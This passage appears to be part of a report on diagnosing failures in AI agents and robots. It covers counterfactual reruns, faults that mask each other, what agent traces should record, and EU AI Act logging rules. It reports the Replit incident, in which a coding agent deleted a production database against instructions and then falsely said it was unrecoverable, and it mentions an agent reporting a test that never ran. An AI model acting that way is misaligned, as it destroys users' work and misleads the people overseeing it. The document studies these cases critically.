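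*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) allows a failure to belong to several categories at once, since an agent may forget a constraint, make a false assumption as a result and then build on the mistake.

### Replacing one part and running again

A more direct way to find a cause is to replace one component with a correct one and run the task many times, as *LADDER* did when it gave its robots a perfect verifier. If the success rate hardly changes, the original component probably wasn't the main limit, at least with the other components unchanged.

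Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should test that claim by saving the system partway through a run, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the agent continue. They cite *ChainSWE*, in which coding agents tried to fix several bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the program, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

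The replacement can be as small as a label for where a piece of text came from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, experimenters took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. It could therefore recognise the error, though someone reading only the original log might conclude that it couldn't.

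Restoring a saved run is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed rule for choosing actions instead of a language model. The saved and restored files were identical, yet the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The files didn't include the position in the random-number sequence, which determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. (The final result was the same in all the runs, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.)

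The experimenter also has to decide where to restart the run. Suppose a robot records "sponge picked up" although its gripper is empty. Correcting only the record shows how the planner would have responded to accurate information. Measuring the full effect of the failed grasp requires restarting before the grasp. With a real robot, engineers can't restore the scene exactly, so they have to set up similar scenes and compare many runs. A person can also stand in for a component, as when Google had a human operator carry out ER 2's instructions.

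In TraceElephant, letting an agent rerun parts of a failed run raised its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers out of 220. The gain was small, but the agent mostly tested one step at a time. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. Where possible, the system varies the model, its written instructions and its tools separately. If it can't isolate the cause of a failure, it labels the failure "multi-cause" or "unknown". This seems wiser than forcing an answer, because a wrong label could lead developers to retrain a model to work around a broken tool.

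### Two faults that hide each other

Testing one replacement at a time can be misleading. For example, a robot's planner might give the right order in 10% of runs, and its controller might carry out a right order 10% of the time. The task needs both to succeed, and they fail independently.

| Version | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| Correct planner | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |
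| Correct controller | 0.1 × 1 | 10% |
| Both correct | 1 × 1 | 100% |

Each repair alone adds nine percentage points to the success rate, but together they add 99. An engineer who tried only one might conclude that the replaced part hardly mattered. Too few reruns would make this mistake more likely, because with only the planner corrected, the chance of seeing no success in ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

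How much blame each part appears to deserve depends on the order of the repairs. The first repair adds nine points and the second adds 90, whichever part comes first. Averaging over both orders gives each part 49.5 points. This average is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from game theory. The split is fair, but it doesn't show that repairing one part alone achieves little.

The opposite can happen when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a planner gives a wrong order in 40% of runs and a broken verifier never notices. If a working verifier would catch every wrong order in time for the planner to correct it, repairing either part raises success from 60% to 100%. The two gains add up to 80 percentage points, although only 40% of runs failed. Testing all four combinations of broken and repaired parts reveals both kinds of interaction, but the number of combinations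 doubles with each additional part.

### What a trace needs to contain

An engineer can rerun a component only if the trace includes that component's inputs. A usable trace of a hybrid agent must include at least the following.

| What to store | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The full input and output of each component, including images | Whether the component had the information it needed |
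| Tool calls and the tools' original replies | Whether a reported result exists |
| Versions of models, controllers, prompts and tool descriptions | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Stored skills as they were at the time, and which ones the agent used | Whether an old lesson caused the mistake |
| Waypoints and latent vectors | Whether a different plan would have changed the movement |
| The time of each input, output and action | Whether a component acted on old information |
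| Triggers, checks and their results | Why control changed hands |
| Random-number state and errors in the surrounding software | Whether a rerun matches, and whether an agent wrote the answer |

Logs often omit the agents' inputs. Who&When, for example, records what the agents produced but not the full text each one received. Chen and colleagues judged that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases. In their tests on TraceElephant, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure was 30% with the full trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% when they also removed the description of the system. Accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

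Early errors are hard to find even with full traces. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy at identifying the faulty step was 52% for errors in the last third of a run and 8% for errors in the first third. A wrong plan at the start may look reasonable until something that depends on it fails.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents that divide a run into timed "spans" for calls to agents, models and tools. A span can include the agent's name, the model, the number of tokens, the tool and any error. Prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results are recorded only if the developer opts in, since they can be large and may contain private information. The default settings therefore record the order and timing of events but not the inputs that helped most in Chen and colleagues' tests.

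The conventions are meant for software, so a robot's latent vectors would need custom fields. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. If each of Helix's vectors had 1,000 two-byte numbers, nine vectors per second would take up about 65 megabytes per hour. An engineer couldn't read the vectors but could use them to rerun System 1. Even a readable plan needs to be tested by rerunning the executor, because the executor may ignore it.

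Robot traces also need to show what physically happened. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) reduces a video to a few frames with a lot of movement and adds times, object positions, the plan if there is one, and a note of whether the gripper gained or lost contact with an object. With these, a vision-language model's accuracy at locating failures rose from 22% to 55% in simulation. On real robots it rose only from 72% to 74%, so the benefit outside simulation is less certain.

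Remote Agent's engineers had an easier job, since they could query the stuck program and read its code. With learned components, an input or version number that was not recorded may be impossible to recover afterwards.

### The Replit database

An agent's description of its own actions can't fill such a gap. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live production database despite his instructions to make no changes. The agent then told him that the database couldn't be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked.

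Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". He said Replit had backups and was starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

The agent's message about the backups was only generated text, like HyperAgent's report of a test that never ran. The result of the rollback was the evidence that counted. To find out why the deletion happened, an engineer would need the commands sent to the database, the permissions in force and the text the agent had received. The agent's later explanation might suggest where to look, but it isn't a record of what caused the command.

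### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database.

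The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in logging. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These rules were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers.

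Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a trace of each component's inputs and outputs. A company could probably comply with logs that show when a robot failed but not whether the planner or the controller caused the failure.
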